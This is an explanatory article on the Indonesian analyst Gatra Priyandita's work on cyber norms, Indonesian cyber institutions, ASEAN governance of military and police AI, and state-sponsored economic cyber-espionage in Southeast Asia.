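# Gatra Priyandita on cyber, technology and AI governance in Southeast Asia

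## Gatra Priyandita's career and the institutions he writes about

Gatra Priyandita is an Indonesian political scientist who writes about cyber and technology policy in Southeast Asia. He is a senior analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra that the Australian government owns. He focuses on the rules for how states should behave online, the theft of business secrets by state-backed hackers, and Indonesia's dealings with Chinese and American technology. He has published little on artificial intelligence, chiefly one article on its use by armed forces and police.

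He earned an honours degree in Asia-Pacific security from the Australian National University (ANU) in 2014, according to Pacific Forum's profile. He then worked as a research assistant at Jinan University in China. He also interned at the Centre for Strategic and International Studies, according to Policy Forum's profile. He returned to ANU for a doctorate under Robert Cribb, a historian of Indonesia.

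### From China policy to cyber policy

His thesis, *Between Honey and Poison* (2022), is about Indonesia's response to China's rise between 1990 and 2016. Priyandita drew on documents, archives and interviews with members of the Indonesian elite. He argues that neorealism, the theory that states respond mainly to shifts in relative power, does not explain the policies Indonesian leaders preferred. They disagreed about what China's rise meant because they disagreed about where Indonesia's main dangers lay, and many of their judgements rested on a persistent sense that the state was too weak to deal with its own problems.

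These disagreements produced a policy with three parts, which Priyandita calls engagement, dominance-denial and indirect balancing. Scholars of "hedging" by smaller states use the same terms. Dominance-denial means working through diplomacy to keep any single power from controlling the region. Indirect balancing means strengthening one's defences and security ties without naming an enemy. In Priyandita's account, Indonesia wanted to gain time in which it could try to condition China to behave in ways that suited Indonesian interests, while profiting from Chinese growth.

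A neorealist could reply that a weaker state, unsure of a stronger one's intentions, has good reason on grounds of power alone to mix cooperation with insurance, so the mixture does not by itself refute the theory. The interviews and archives are stronger evidence because they bear on the reasons officials had, although officials may also revise their reasons in hindsight. Recent evidence from cyberspace casts doubt on whether the conditioning worked. Wibisono (2025), a scholar of international security at Universitas Indonesia, notes that despite its cyber cooperation agreement with China, Indonesia remains a prime target of state-sponsored attacks, including some that investigators attribute to Winnti, a hacking group with links to China.

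Priyandita moved into cyber policy as he was finishing his doctorate; Policy Forum lists him as an ASPI analyst while he was still a candidate. In November 2021 he and Benjamin Herscovitch wrote in The Interpreter, the Lowy Institute's online magazine, about Indonesia's unease over AUKUS, the pact through which Australia is to acquire nuclear-powered submarines. By May 2022 he was leading an ASPI project on the theft of intellectual property by hacking, according to Pacific Forum's notice of a talk by him (2022). His later reports on economic cyber-espionage cover the same subject. Also in 2022, the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, published a study of Huawei in Indonesia by Priyandita, Herscovitch and Dirk van der Kley, which combined his earlier interest in China with his newer one in technology.

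Priyandita then turned to Indonesian institutions. *Indonesia needs a cyber ambassador, but that is not all*, a January 2024 commentary he wrote with Habib for The Jakarta Post, supported the presidential candidate Ganjar Pranowo's proposal for a dedicated cyber envoy. In April 2025 Priyandita and Christian Guntur Lebang published "Indonesia's cyber soldiers: Armed without a compass" in The Strategist, ASPI's online magazine. That August he returned to conventional defence policy with *Australia–Indonesia defence and security partnership* (Graham and Priyandita, 2025), which examined how two neighbours with unequal aspirations might deal with common threats.

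Fulcrum, the commentary site of the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, lists two pieces under Priyandita's name alone. One is about economic espionage. The other, "When Regulating AI, ASEAN Should Remain Committed to Responsible Behaviour", applies an idea from cyber diplomacy to soldiers and police. Much of his other work has co-authors, who share responsibility for its arguments.

The latest dated source for his post is Hasanuddin University's *Strategic Competition in the Cyber Space of the Indo-Pacific* (2026), which introduces him, for a lecture on 28 January 2026, as a senior analyst in ASPI's Cyber, Technology and Security Program. Undated profiles list two other roles. The ANU Indonesia Institute lists him as a visiting fellow in ANU's Department of Political and Social Change. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, lists him as co-lead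 for the Indo-Pacific in its Global Partnership for Responsible Cyber Behaviour, which it describes as a network that maps what different countries understand by responsible conduct online.

### ASPI and its money

The Australian government set up ASPI in 2001 as a company it wholly owns. In the financial year 2024–25, the institute published 34 reports and 995 Strategist articles on subjects from the defence budget to food security (ASPI 2026).

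The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) gets most of its money from the Australian government. In 2023–24, the Department of Defence provided A$4 million in core funding, or 32.8 per cent of revenue, and other federal agencies provided a further 28.8 per cent (ASPI 2025). Overseas governments supplied 14.1 per cent and the private sector 6.4 per cent. In 2019–20, the federal share was somewhat higher, at about 67 per cent, and Defence also contributed A$4 million (ASPI 2021). The Department of Defence's *Entity contracts reporting calendar year 2024* (2025) lists the grant behind this core funding as A$35.5 million from August 2018 to June 2025.

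ASPI describes itself as independent and non-partisan, and cites safeguards of its own design, including internal and external peer review and the publication of its funding sources. ASPI's ownership matters most where Priyandita's subjects directly involve Australian policy, such as Chinese hacking, Australia's defence ties to Indonesia, and Huawei, which Australia shut out of its 5G networks in 2018. Funding information can't prove a particular argument wrong, but it is a reason to look for corroboration from outside Australia when an ASPI report agrees with Australian government policy.

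In October 2025 ASPI and Universitas Indonesia also launched an online course in cyber diplomacy, with support from Australia's foreign ministry. An article in The Strategist, *Indonesia's first virtual cyber diplomacy course* (2025), describes Indonesia's contributions to international cyber talks as reactive and presents the course as a partial remedy. The course is an example of cyber capacity-building, which means training, funding and institutional help that let a state protect its networks and take part in diplomacy about them.

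### Cyberspace in four layers

In the January 2026 lecture, Priyandita described cyberspace as four connected layers: physical, logical, content and social. The American computer scientist David Clark proposed a similar model in 2010. Hasanuddin University's summary of the lecture does not give a threat for each layer. Indonesian cases of such threats are easy to find, though none of them are Priyandita's own examples.

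The physical layer consists of cables, servers, data centres and devices. A ship's anchor can damage this layer by severing a submarine cable, which better software would not prevent. Nezar Patria, Indonesia's deputy minister of communication and digital affairs, has called for the country to treat cables and data centres as security assets, according to the Indonesian National Police's *Vice Minister Nezar Emphasized Cyber Security as the Central Figures*.

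The logical layer consists of software and the protocols that let machines work together. Malicious code operates at this layer, and Indonesia's best-known case is the ransomware that locked a national data centre in June 2024.

Content means the data people store and send, which intruders can steal or falsify. At the launch of a handbook ASPI produced with Universitas Indonesia, Wibisono said thieves had obtained more than 315,000 Indonesian digital credentials in the first half of 2024, according to ANTARA, the national news agency.

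The social layer consists of the people and groups who use all this, and the threat there is manipulation. Fisipol UGM's *CfDS Holds DigiTalk, Emphasizing the Importance of Mainstreaming Social Cybersecurity* (2025) reports that speakers at a Gadjah Mada University forum distinguished attempts to sway the behaviour of communities from attempts to steal their passwords.

Incidents rarely affect only one layer. The 2024 ransomware attack targeted the logical layer, but it also made government records unusable and left travellers queuing at airports. The layers are therefore more useful for listing what needs protection than for deciding which agency should protect it.

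### The UN norms and ASEAN

The standard Priyandita applies to states comes from the United Nations. In 2015 a group of government experts from twenty countries agreed on 11 cyber norms, non-binding expectations about what states should or should not do with information and communication technologies. The General Assembly then called on all members to be guided by the experts' report in Resolution 70/237. The resolution also came up in the discussion at Priyandita's lecture.

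Under the norms, for example, a state should not knowingly let anyone use its territory for internationally wrongful acts online. It should not carry out or support operations that breach international law and intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. It also should not harm other countries' computer emergency response teams, the technicians who deal with incidents, or use its own team to attack.

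Diplomats use "responsible state behaviour in cyberspace" for the wider framework, which combines the norms with existing international law, capacity-building and confidence-building measures. Confidence-building measures include exchanging contact points, so that governments can reach each other before they misread an incident. Wibisono records Indonesia's support for moving the UN talks into a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism.

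A government can deny knowing about hackers on its territory, and no court or inspectorate rules on whether a state has followed a norm. Supporters of the norms respond that a common text at least gives governments agreed language for complaints, and that rival powers are unlikely to accept a binding treaty with inspections.

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which has had 11 members since Timor-Leste joined in October 2025, endorsed the 11 norms in principle in 2018. Going beyond endorsement would require consultation and consensus under its charter, which in practice means that no member objects strongly enough to block a proposal. If members cannot agree, the question goes to the heads of government, who also decide by consensus. The charter also commits members to non-interference in one another's internal affairs. Governments that remembered colonial rule and Cold War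 intervention had strong reasons to want this principle.

In cyber policy, then, ASEAN can publish guides, hold exercises and exchange information, but it has little power to make a member change its laws or investigate hackers on its soil. It usually produces voluntary texts, such as the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics of February 2024. This arrangement allows governments with very different political systems to work together, but only as fast as the most reluctant one will go. Even Shives and Fatahillah, who want much tighter cyber command inside Indonesia, accept this limit. In *A Comprehensive Cyber Defense Framework for the Indonesian National Armed Forces*, they advise Jakarta to be open with its neighbours about its military cyber plans and not to press its model on them.

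### Who does what in Indonesia

Six Indonesian bodies share responsibility for cyber matters. The division of roles below follows Shives and Fatahillah for the domestic agencies and Priyandita and Habib for diplomacy.

| Body | Main cyber role |
|---|---|
| National Cyber and Crypto Agency (BSSN) | Coordinates cybersecurity across government; leads technical cooperation with individual countries |
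| Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs | Runs government digital infrastructure, including the national data centre |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Leads most multilateral negotiations |
| National police (Polri) | Investigate cybercrime |
| State Intelligence Agency (BIN) | Conducts cyber intelligence |
| Armed forces (TNI) | Defend military networks through a cyber unit of roughly 150 to 200 people |

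Priyandita and Habib began with the split in Indonesia's cyber diplomacy. Australia, the Netherlands, Mexico and Brazil each have a cyber ambassador who speaks for the whole government on matters from international law to confidence-building. Indonesia had no cyber ambassador, and foreign partners dealt with the foreign ministry or BSSN depending on the subject. An ambassador would give them a single point of contact but would do less for coordination at home, and Priyandita and Habib concede in their commentary's title that the post "is not all" Indonesia needs.

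The ransomware attack five months later exposed weak coordination within Indonesia. On 20 June 2024, immigration officers at Jakarta's main airport found their systems locked. Attackers had encrypted the data centre with Brain Cipher ransomware and demanded US$8 million, which the government refused to pay. Shives and Fatahillah count 210 affected agencies, while Fatahillah's solo article in The Interpreter, *Indonesia's cyber coordinator*, gives 282. Recovery took weeks. BSSN was the official coordinator but could not compel other agencies to act, and several had ignored its rules on backups. The armed forces had no mandate to help.

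Fatahillah concludes that Indonesia lacks authority more than technical skill, and that a unified command might have cut the paralysis from weeks to days, though that estimate is conjecture. No commander could have restored backups that agencies had never made, so authority would have mattered most before the attack, when BSSN might have enforced its own rules. Lebang (2025), in *Indonesia's cyber force debate misses the real battle*, instead saw the real shortage as one of talent. He was writing days after the defence minister, Sjafrie Sjamsoeddin, dropped the idea of a separate cyber service within the armed forces.

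The military's role is the most contentious. After the fall of President Suharto in 1998, reformers pushed the armed forces out of civilian affairs, which is one reason they stood aside in 2024. Law No. 3/2025 now gives them a cybersecurity mandate, though Fatahillah notes that it sets up no joint command with BSSN and does not define when the military may act. A draft cybersecurity bill went further. Its Article 56 would let military personnel investigate cybercrimes alongside the police and the communications ministry, according to The Jakarta Post's *Democracy firewall* (2025). Critics fear that the military's new cyber role will bring the armed forces back into civilian life through the internet.

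## Responsible behaviour: from cyber norms to military and police AI

Priyandita's one article on AI, *When Regulating AI, ASEAN Should Remain Committed to Responsible Behaviour* (2024), also raises the worry that new technology will extend the power of soldiers and police over civilians. In it he considers what Southeast Asian governments owe their own citizens when security forces adopt AI. He starts from cyber diplomacy, where these governments have subscribed in principle to the 11 UN cyber norms through ASEAN, which he calls the only regional organisation to do so. They also want international legal and normative limits on military AI, while their own armed forces and police are taking up the technology. He concludes that they can prove their commitment to responsible state behaviour only by using AI responsibly at home.

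Priyandita gives no example of the diplomatic advocacy. The Philippines, for example, has sought a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. Not every ASEAN member has sought such a treaty.

He writes much more about how militaries and police are adopting AI. Singapore showed AI-driven ground vehicles and drones at a 2023 exercise in the United States. It is developing autonomous submarines, partly with Australia, and uses AI in training, logistics and intelligence collection. Indonesia was well behind, but was acquiring 13 AI-enabled long-range radars from the French company Thales and 12 surveillance drones from Turkish Aerospace. Thai police were exploring AI for the Immigration Bureau's biometric identification system and working with Bangkok's city administration to introduce cameras that identify pickpockets. The Philippine police chief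 was considering a five-year "smart policing" plan.

Some of these were working systems in 2024 and others were only plans, but the general trend is clear. ASEAN's defence ministers acknowledged in February 2025 that their forces were incorporating AI into military applications. At a meeting of regional defence institutes, an Indonesian brigadier general, Tarsisius Yoga Pranoto, called it a strategic necessity, according to a record published by Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS).

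Priyandita accepts that the technology has benefits. An uncrewed submarine on a reconnaissance mission, for example, puts no sailors at risk. But he warns of mass surveillance and of biased systems that treat ethnic minorities unfairly. He adds that relying on AI in war can reduce human involvement in gathering information, analysing it and deciding what to do, which makes mistakes more likely and makes it harder to say who is accountable for them. His regional evidence of bias comes from speech and image recognition and credit scoring, not from police or military systems, so his case for regulating police and military AI is precautionary.

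### Four proposals and the Bangkok cameras

Priyandita makes four proposals but does not apply them to any specific case. The Bangkok cameras, which he mentions in one sentence, are a useful test. Suppose they compare faces in a crowd with a police list of suspected pickpockets and alert an officer when they find a match.

Priyandita wants specific rules on the human role in decisions, especially decisions to use force. He thinks general principles such as privacy are not enough, and that officials should also make sure security forces' use of AI complies with their country's obligations under international law. For the cameras, the most important rule is the one governing what an officer may do after an alert.

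An invented example shows why. Cameras scan 100,000 people in a day, 20 of whom are on the list. The software recognises 90 per cent of the listed faces and wrongly matches 1 per cent of everyone else. It produces 18 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than two alerts in a hundred are right. A sensible rule might let an officer take a closer look after an alert, but not search or arrest anyone without other evidence. This rule would still be necessary with better software. If the rate of false matches fell to 0.01 per cent, there would be about 10 false alerts for every 18 correct ones, so more than a third would point to the wrong person. Officers would also probably check the alerts less, because they would have more reason to trust the system.

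Priyandita next proposes active oversight by parliamentarians, civil society and experts, who would also help write AI principles suited to each country. Thai legislators could require the police to publish the number of alerts, stops and errors, and to report whether the errors affected particular ethnic groups more than others. Outside experts could test the software. Civil society groups could object if the police began adding protesters to a list meant for thieves. Thailand's data protection law is a weak substitute for such scrutiny because it exempts public bodies responsible for state security and public safety.

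This proposal depends on institutions that parts of the region lack. Vietnam and Laos are one-party states, and Brunei has no elected legislature. A parliamentary hearing on police cameras is much easier to imagine in Manila or Jakarta than in Vientiane.

Security forces must also defend themselves against attackers who use AI. Priyandita warns that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, help states and criminals to break into networks, and that armies and police are prime targets. As an example of a sensible precaution, he cites the Philippine defence forces' ban on apps that use AI to generate personal portraits. The Bangkok system would hold more valuable data than those apps collect. An intruder could copy its list of faces, delete an accomplice from it or add an innocent person. The police would therefore need to control and record every change to the list, and to have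 a plan for working without the cameras.

Finally, he wants ASEAN governments to begin talks on military and police AI that include experts and civil society. Members could compare methods of oversight and build confidence by being open about the systems they use. Thai police, for example, could share their error rates with Philippine colleagues before Manila settles its own plans. As a confidence-building measure, openness suits Singapore's autonomous submarines much better than the police cameras. A neighbour that did not know a submarine's purpose might take it for a hostile vessel, whereas using cameras to detect pickpockets in Bangkok does not threaten Malaysia.

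### What ASEAN has agreed

The ASEAN AI Guide, which Priyandita cites as the region's existing set of principles, does not fill the gap he describes. ASEAN (2024) wrote it for organisations that use AI in "commercial and non-military or dual-use applications". It is unclear whether this wording covers dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military purposes, but it plainly excludes purely military systems. Priyandita does not mention this exclusion, although it strengthens his argument. In *From Paper to Practice*, an analysis for the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute, Fong (2024) describes the guide as practical advice for organisations, not a policy playbook for governments.

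The guide does not exclude the police, and its case studies include Singaporean government bodies. The Bangkok police could therefore follow it if they wished, although much of the advice assumes a company with commercial objectives. Its seven principles include transparency, fairness, privacy and human accountability. The most useful part for Priyandita's purposes is a method for deciding how closely people should control a system. An organisation estimates how likely harm is and how severe it would be, then chooses among three arrangements:

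- **Human-in-the-loop:** the system only makes recommendations, and a person decides.
- **Human-over-the-loop:** the system acts under the supervision of a person who can step in.
- **Human-out-of-the-loop:** the system acts alone, and nobody can override it.

Where harm is both likely and severe, ASEAN recommends keeping a human in the loop. A wrongful arrest is a serious harm, so the Bangkok cameras would probably fall into this category. The guide also warns about "rubber stamping", in which people grow so used to approving an accurate system's outputs that they miss its occasional errors. Much of what Priyandita's first proposal needs is already in a text that ASEAN governments have endorsed. But each organisation assesses its own risks, and no outside body checks their assessments.

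A supplement on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, followed in January 2025. ASEAN (2025) addresses it directly to policymakers. It covers six risks, including deepfakes, disinformation and embedded bias, and makes recommendations in nine areas, including incident reporting and testing. It also discusses the risks of more advanced future models, which it describes as not yet widespread in the region. The supplement keeps the original guide's definitions and recommendations unless it says otherwise, and it is not a code for soldiers or police.

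ASEAN's defence ministers addressed military AI a month later in *Cooperation in the Field of Artificial Intelligence in the Defence Sector* (2025). They committed to promoting accountable use of AI, on the principle that "accountability and responsibility can never be transferred to machines". They also promised to exchange lessons and conduct joint training and research. The risks they named included an arms race, miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict.

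This comes close to two of Priyandita's proposals, on the human role in decisions to use force and on regional exchange of practice. But the ministers put human judgement and control over force in the preamble, where they recognise a need for safeguards, and not among their commitments. They did not say what level of control a weapon requires, or mention police, parliaments or civil society. The ministers did not cite Priyandita, and the UN was already discussing military AI, so the overlap is not evidence that he influenced them.

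ASEAN's defence work also depends on a chair that rotates every year. In Free Malaysia Today's *Asean urged to address AI threats amid South China Sea tensions* (2025), Faizal Abdul Rahman, a research fellow at RSIS, urged Malaysia to work with the Philippines, the next chair, to keep AI on the agenda. Ministers adopted another joint statement on AI that autumn, according to The Star's *ADMM adopts Asean observer team, disaster protocol and AI defence statement* (2025). Singapore took over the chair on 29 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore takes over ASEAN defence meetings chairmanship from the Philippines* (2026). According to Priyandita, Singapore has far more experience of military AI than Indonesia, which could help it lead detailed talks, though it also has more to disclose.

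Civil society has a formal role only in civilian AI governance. In October 2025 ASEAN leaders agreed to create an AI Safety Network (ASEAN AI SAFE) to share research and help governments develop safeguards. The network supports ASEAN's digital officials, who do not command armies or police forces. CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* explains that the network is voluntary and non-binding, and that the leaders' declaration lists civil society among its partners. Malaysia will host the secretariat in Kuala Lumpur, according to The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026). In July 2026 ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao (2026), said in *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* that ASEAN would formally establish the network before the end of the year.

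### From conduct between states to policing at home

Priyandita's argument moves from how states treat each other to how they treat their own people, and good conduct in one does not guarantee good conduct in the other. A government could leave its neighbours' power grids alone and answer their requests for help after a cyberattack, yet still install cameras throughout its cities to watch its critics. Under most of the cyber norms, other states would have no grounds to complain about that surveillance.

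Priyandita could have used one of the framework's 11 norms to connect it to police AI. Under that norm, states should respect UN resolutions on human rights online, including the right to privacy. The norm applies to what a government does inside its own borders. He instead appeals more broadly to national obligations under international law, which vary. Thailand, Indonesia and the Philippines are parties to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects people against arbitrary interference with their privacy. Singapore is not, so a camera that could raise a treaty question in Bangkok would not raise one there.

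The argument from credibility also works better for armies than for police. A navy that lets an autonomous vessel fire without human approval may use it against a neighbour, so other states can infer something from its domestic rules about how it will behave in a crisis. They can infer much less from rules on cameras used to catch pickpockets. A critic could add that states have often reached useful arms agreements with governments whose domestic conduct they deplored. Good conduct at home may make a state more persuasive, but Priyandita does not show that diplomacy fails without it. Police AI needs rules mainly because it can harm the people it watches, a reason that does not depend on ASEAN's endorsement of cyber norms.

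### The dispute over voluntary rules

Priyandita concedes that a conversation about military and police AI will be difficult "in a region where sovereignty is paramount". ASEAN usually responds with a voluntary text, and there are good arguments for doing so. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* presents this light touch as a response to members' differences in digital readiness, systems of government and institutional capacity. The council speaks for American companies, which have reasons to prefer light regulation, but the differences are real. Laos might need years to apply a rule that Singapore could apply in a month. ASEAN (2024) noted that most members had also taken a soft approach in their national policies, so a strict regional rule would have gone further than their own laws. Vietnam has since passed a law on AI.

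Voluntary texts are also quick to revise. ASEAN supplemented its guide to cover generative AI within a year, and governments that decide by consensus could hardly have amended a treaty that fast. Such texts may gradually change behaviour too. Phar Kim Beng, writing in Malay Mail (2026), accepts that a separate international declaration on military AI is non-binding, hard to verify and weakly enforced, but argues that even imperfect norms can shape what states do over time.

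The case against voluntary guidance is strongest for the security forces. Companies may follow it to win customers or reassure investors, but soldiers and police lack these incentives and have reasons to keep their methods secret. They may also fear falling behind: RSIS's *AI in Defence* cites China's use of DeepSeek's AI in combat simulations and an American plan to keep superiority in cyber operations. The February 2025 defence statement contains no deadline, reporting duty or review procedure, so a government could sign it and change nothing without formal consequence.

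Binding law can restrict police use of facial recognition. Under the European Union's AI Act, police may use it in real time in public only for a few purposes, such as finding trafficking victims or suspects in listed serious crimes, which do not include pickpocketing. But even the EU exempted military uses of AI from the Act.

ASEAN sometimes makes binding rules despite its respect for sovereignty. On 14 November 2026 its members signed a Digital Economy Framework Agreement, which Kao had described in July as legally binding. Cepeda (2026) reports in *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* that it sets common rules on digital trade, data flows, cybersecurity and AI, with members moving at different speeds. Governments accepted these constraints for the sake of trade, but they have no comparable incentive to give one another access to their police databases. Kao also described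 the agreement's AI element as a matter of cooperation.

The sovereignty objection applies to only part of what Priyandita proposes. Regional talks need other governments' consent, but each country can write rules on the human role, parliamentary oversight and protection against attack into its own law and enforce them in its own courts. Thailand could forbid arrests based on a camera alert alone without the agreement of other ASEAN members. The obstacle to such limits is domestic, because the ministers who would have to propose them are often the ones who want the cameras.

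## Cyber-espionage, public attribution and the skills to respond

Much of Priyandita's other work concerns economic cyber-espionage, in which a state backs hackers who steal business secrets or other intellectual property (IP) to give companies a commercial advantage. The hackers might take a chemical formula, an unreleased design or a rival's bid for a contract.

Economic espionage differs from other hacking in its purpose. A government that reads a foreign minister's email before a summit is spying for political reasons, and a gang that locks a hospital's files for ransom is committing an ordinary crime. In the 2022 Fulcrum article *Southeast Asia Should Confront Threat of Economic Espionage*, Priyandita gives the example of Mofang, a hacking group that the security company Fox-IT found in Myanmar. Mofang was targeting direct competitors of Chinese firms, which suggests a commercial motive.

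Many cases are less clear. According to The Strategist's *Combating the cyber heists that are costing the global economy*, the United States says that the Winnti group, also called APT41, attacked the video games industry for its own benefit while carrying out state-sponsored operations that matched China's industrial plans.

### The 2015 commitment

In September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping reached an understanding that neither country would conduct or knowingly support such theft. Two months later, in Antalya, the leaders of the G20 group of large economies agreed that "no country should conduct or support ICT-enabled theft of intellectual property" with the intent of giving companies a competitive advantage. The pledge is separate from the 11 UN norms and carries no penalties. Indonesia is the only ASEAN member in the G20.

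The pledge's wording about intent means that it does not cover a lot of spying. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the US National Security Agency had targeted Petrobras, Brazil's state oil company. American officials replied that they did not steal trade secrets for American firms. If that was true, the operation would not have broken the pledge, even if the pledge had been in force at the time.

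Priyandita and Hogeveen (2025) write in *State-sponsored economic cyber-espionage for commercial purposes* that China has given no matching assurance and that its law has no equivalent concept of economic espionage. They suggest that Obama and Xi may have weakened their agreement by not defining the line between commercial and national-security hacking. That line is especially hard to draw in a country whose government owns many of the largest companies.

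Priyandita and Hogeveen derive three expectations from the G20 text. States should be able to give assurances that they do not steal IP for their own industries, offer IP holders legal protection, and reach a level of cybersecurity that protects IP-intensive sectors. The last two are responsibilities of potential victims, which is why much of the ASPI project concerns the defences of countries not accused of IP theft.

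### What the 2022 figures measure

The project's first report, ASPI's *State-sponsored economic cyber-espionage for commercial purposes* (2022), has the same main title as the 2025 study. Priyandita wrote the 2022 report with Bart Hogeveen, an ASPI colleague, and Ben Stevens. They analysed public records of attacks on companies and universities. The project's figures draw on the Cyber Operations Tracker, a list of publicly known state-sponsored operations maintained by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

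Only about 40 state-sponsored espionage operations became public between 2014 and 2016, but hundreds have since. The Strategist's *State-sponsored economic cyber espionage for commercial purposes on the rise*, which introduced the report, says such espionage dipped temporarily after the G20 pledge and then tripled between 2017 and 2022. Later ASPI texts give a fourfold rise, but they count from 2015.

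Southeast Asia's share of recorded incidents affecting private firms and universities rose from 3.6 per cent in 2014 to 15.4 per cent in 2020. Over the same period, Latin America's share doubled to 7.3 per cent, while South Asia's rose only from 6.4 to 7.3 per cent. These figures come from *Combatting the Threat of Cyber-Enabled IP Theft* (Priyandita, Prakash and Hogeveen 2023), a policy brief for the G20 that reproduces the 2022 data.

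The Strategist's *Silence as strategy* (2025) misstates this trend. It says states targeted 3.6 per cent of all the companies and universities in the world in 2014, which would mean millions of organisations. It also says the figure had "nearly quintupled" by 2020, although the rise from 3.6 to 15.4 per cent is about 4.3-fold.

ASPI's texts also differ on where most victims are. The 2022 launch article placed most cases in advanced economies, whereas Priyandita and Hogeveen put nearly 60 per cent of the reported cases in 2020 in developing regions. Both could be true if the launch article's claim covers the whole period, but anyone quoting the 60 per cent figure should give the year.

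Public counts show that states hack companies in Southeast Asia and give a minimum number of cases, but they are much weaker evidence of how fast the practice is growing. If hackers break into 100 companies every year and investigators go from finding 10 of the break-ins to finding 30, the recorded total triples even though theft has not increased. ASPI acknowledges that many thefts never become public. This means the counts are too low, but it doesn't show whether the recorded trend is accurate.

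The tracker also covers more than commercial theft. Priyandita and colleagues note that only 20 to 30 per cent of the espionage operations recorded since 2020 targeted firms or universities. Some of those had other aims. For example, a spy may break into a telephone company to follow a dissident's calls.

Estimates of financial loss are also uncertain. Discussing state-sponsored theft in his Fulcrum article, Priyandita says the United States loses up to US$600 billion a year. The Strategist's article on cyber heists uses the same figure for IP theft in general, a much wider category.

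A government can learn more by studying its own economy. A 2022 article in The Strategist criticised Australia for having no estimate of what IP theft cost it. In July 2025 Australia's domestic intelligence agency and its Institute of Criminology published an estimate of the cost of espionage, which covered private-sector losses and firms' spending on cyber defence, according to the Australia-China Relations Institute (2026). The Indonesia chapter of ASPI's 2025 report recommends a similar study for Indonesian businesses and universities.

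### Eleven emerging economies

For the 2025 study, Priyandita, Hogeveen and a group of mostly local contributors assessed 11 emerging economies on two scales. "Risk" measures how attractive a country is to thieves, based on the size and vitality of its knowledge economy and its foreign ties. "Preparedness" measures how well the country protects IP and regulates and polices its networks. The contributors combined the two scales into three ratings.

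| Rating | Meaning | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Highly vulnerable | Increased risk, inadequate preparation, or both | India, Mexico, Brazil, Indonesia |
| Moderately vulnerable | Lower risk, better preparation, or both | Argentina, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand, Vietnam |
| Alert | Not a present target, or sufficiently prepared for its current risk | Colombia, Peru |

Countries with less to steal can rate well even without good defences. Peru and Colombia are examples, with relatively weak IP systems and modest cybersecurity. Malaysia is the best prepared, but its knowledge economy is also the most at risk, so it ends up in the middle group. If Peru built a successful biotechnology industry and changed nothing else, its rating would get worse.

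Indonesia's rating is mainly due to poor preparation. The country spent 0.24 per cent of GDP on research and development in 2021, or about US$2.1 billion. Argentina, which the study places in the middle group, spent almost the same amount in 2020. But Indonesia's digital economy is growing fast, and Chinese and Japanese companies compete for its strategic contracts. According to the chapter, this rivalry gives unscrupulous governments a reason to hack.

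Indonesia's defences are weak. BSSN, the national cyber agency, lacks resources and strong legal standing, and the police leave many attacks uninvestigated. The national cybersecurity strategy does not cover innovation. Only about 70,000 of the country's 64 million small and medium-sized businesses have registered any IP, mostly trademarks. The authors consider corruption Indonesia's biggest challenge, because it weakens law enforcement and gives foreign actors a way to gain access.

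Direct evidence of theft is much scarcer. *Indonesia*, the online version of the chapter, which Priyandita co-wrote with Putri, Heryanto and others, lists four reported hacking campaigns that reached the country. All four hit many countries at once, and the list doesn't name any Indonesian company or describe any stolen secret. In the earliest, which investigators reported in 2011, one of more than 70 victims was Indonesian. The rating is therefore a judgement about Indonesia's exposure, not a finding that the country has already lost a great deal.

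The US State Department paid for the study. Priyandita and Hogeveen call it an independent assessment, and its ratings do not favour America's friends, since India, a partner in the Quad security grouping, is rated worst. But the United States helped to create the 2015 rule and accuses China of breaking it, and the study recommends that the United States and its security partners keep warning other countries about the danger. It also cites the US Trade Representative's watch lists, which serve American trade policy and include nine of the 11 countries, as evidence of weak IP protection. The funding probably matters most for the choice of subject. Indonesians still regard IP theft as a relatively low threat, as Putri and colleagues acknowledge, and a study paid for by the Indonesian government might have begun with ransomware.

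### Naming a culprit

Attribution means identifying who carried out a cyber operation, and public attribution means a government openly names the culprit. To prove a breach of the G20 pledge, investigators would need to show who broke in, whether the hackers worked for a state, why they took the data and whether a competing company received it. They may be able to identify the hackers from malicious code and rented servers, but they usually need secret intelligence or a source inside the company that benefited to establish the rest.

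A few governments have publicly blamed other states for economic cyber-espionage. The United States indicted Chinese military officers in 2014, and in 2018 Britain held China's Ministry of State Security responsible for a campaign to steal intellectual property in Europe, Asia and America. None of the 11 governments in the ASPI study has publicly attributed a case of economic cyber-espionage.

Southeast Asian governments are almost as reluctant to talk about political spying. In 2025 Google revealed a campaign that had targeted diplomats in the region since March, partly through hotel wi-fi. Between 20 and 24 officials and staff, most of them in Southeast Asia, had downloaded malware. Investigators linked the hackers to Mustang Panda, a group with documented ties to China's Ministry of State Security, but did not establish which part of the Chinese government had sponsored the operation.

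*Silence as strategy*, which reflects thinking at ASPI though not necessarily Priyandita's own, gives three reasons why the region's governments rarely respond in public. Few have good enough intelligence to identify a sponsor with confidence, and they distrust the commercial firms that offer to do so. Espionage seldom causes a visible crisis that forces leaders to act. They also fear retaliation from China, which is very important to their economies. Indonesia, for example, trades about three times as much with China (US$114 billion) as with the United States.

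Beijing says it opposes all cyberattacks. It has never acknowledged that its security services conduct cyber operations, and it dismisses accusations that they do as baseless attempts by the United States and its allies to discredit China. Priyandita and Hogeveen reply that ample public evidence contradicts this. But much of that evidence comes from Western governments and security companies, so a Southeast Asian minister who repeats it must either trust them or have independent proof.

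A government that names a culprit can alert companies to the danger, justify spending on defence and make it easier for other victims to speak up. It may also lose trade, expose its intelligence sources or accuse the wrong state. A private complaint avoids most of these risks and lets the other side change its behaviour without admitting anything.

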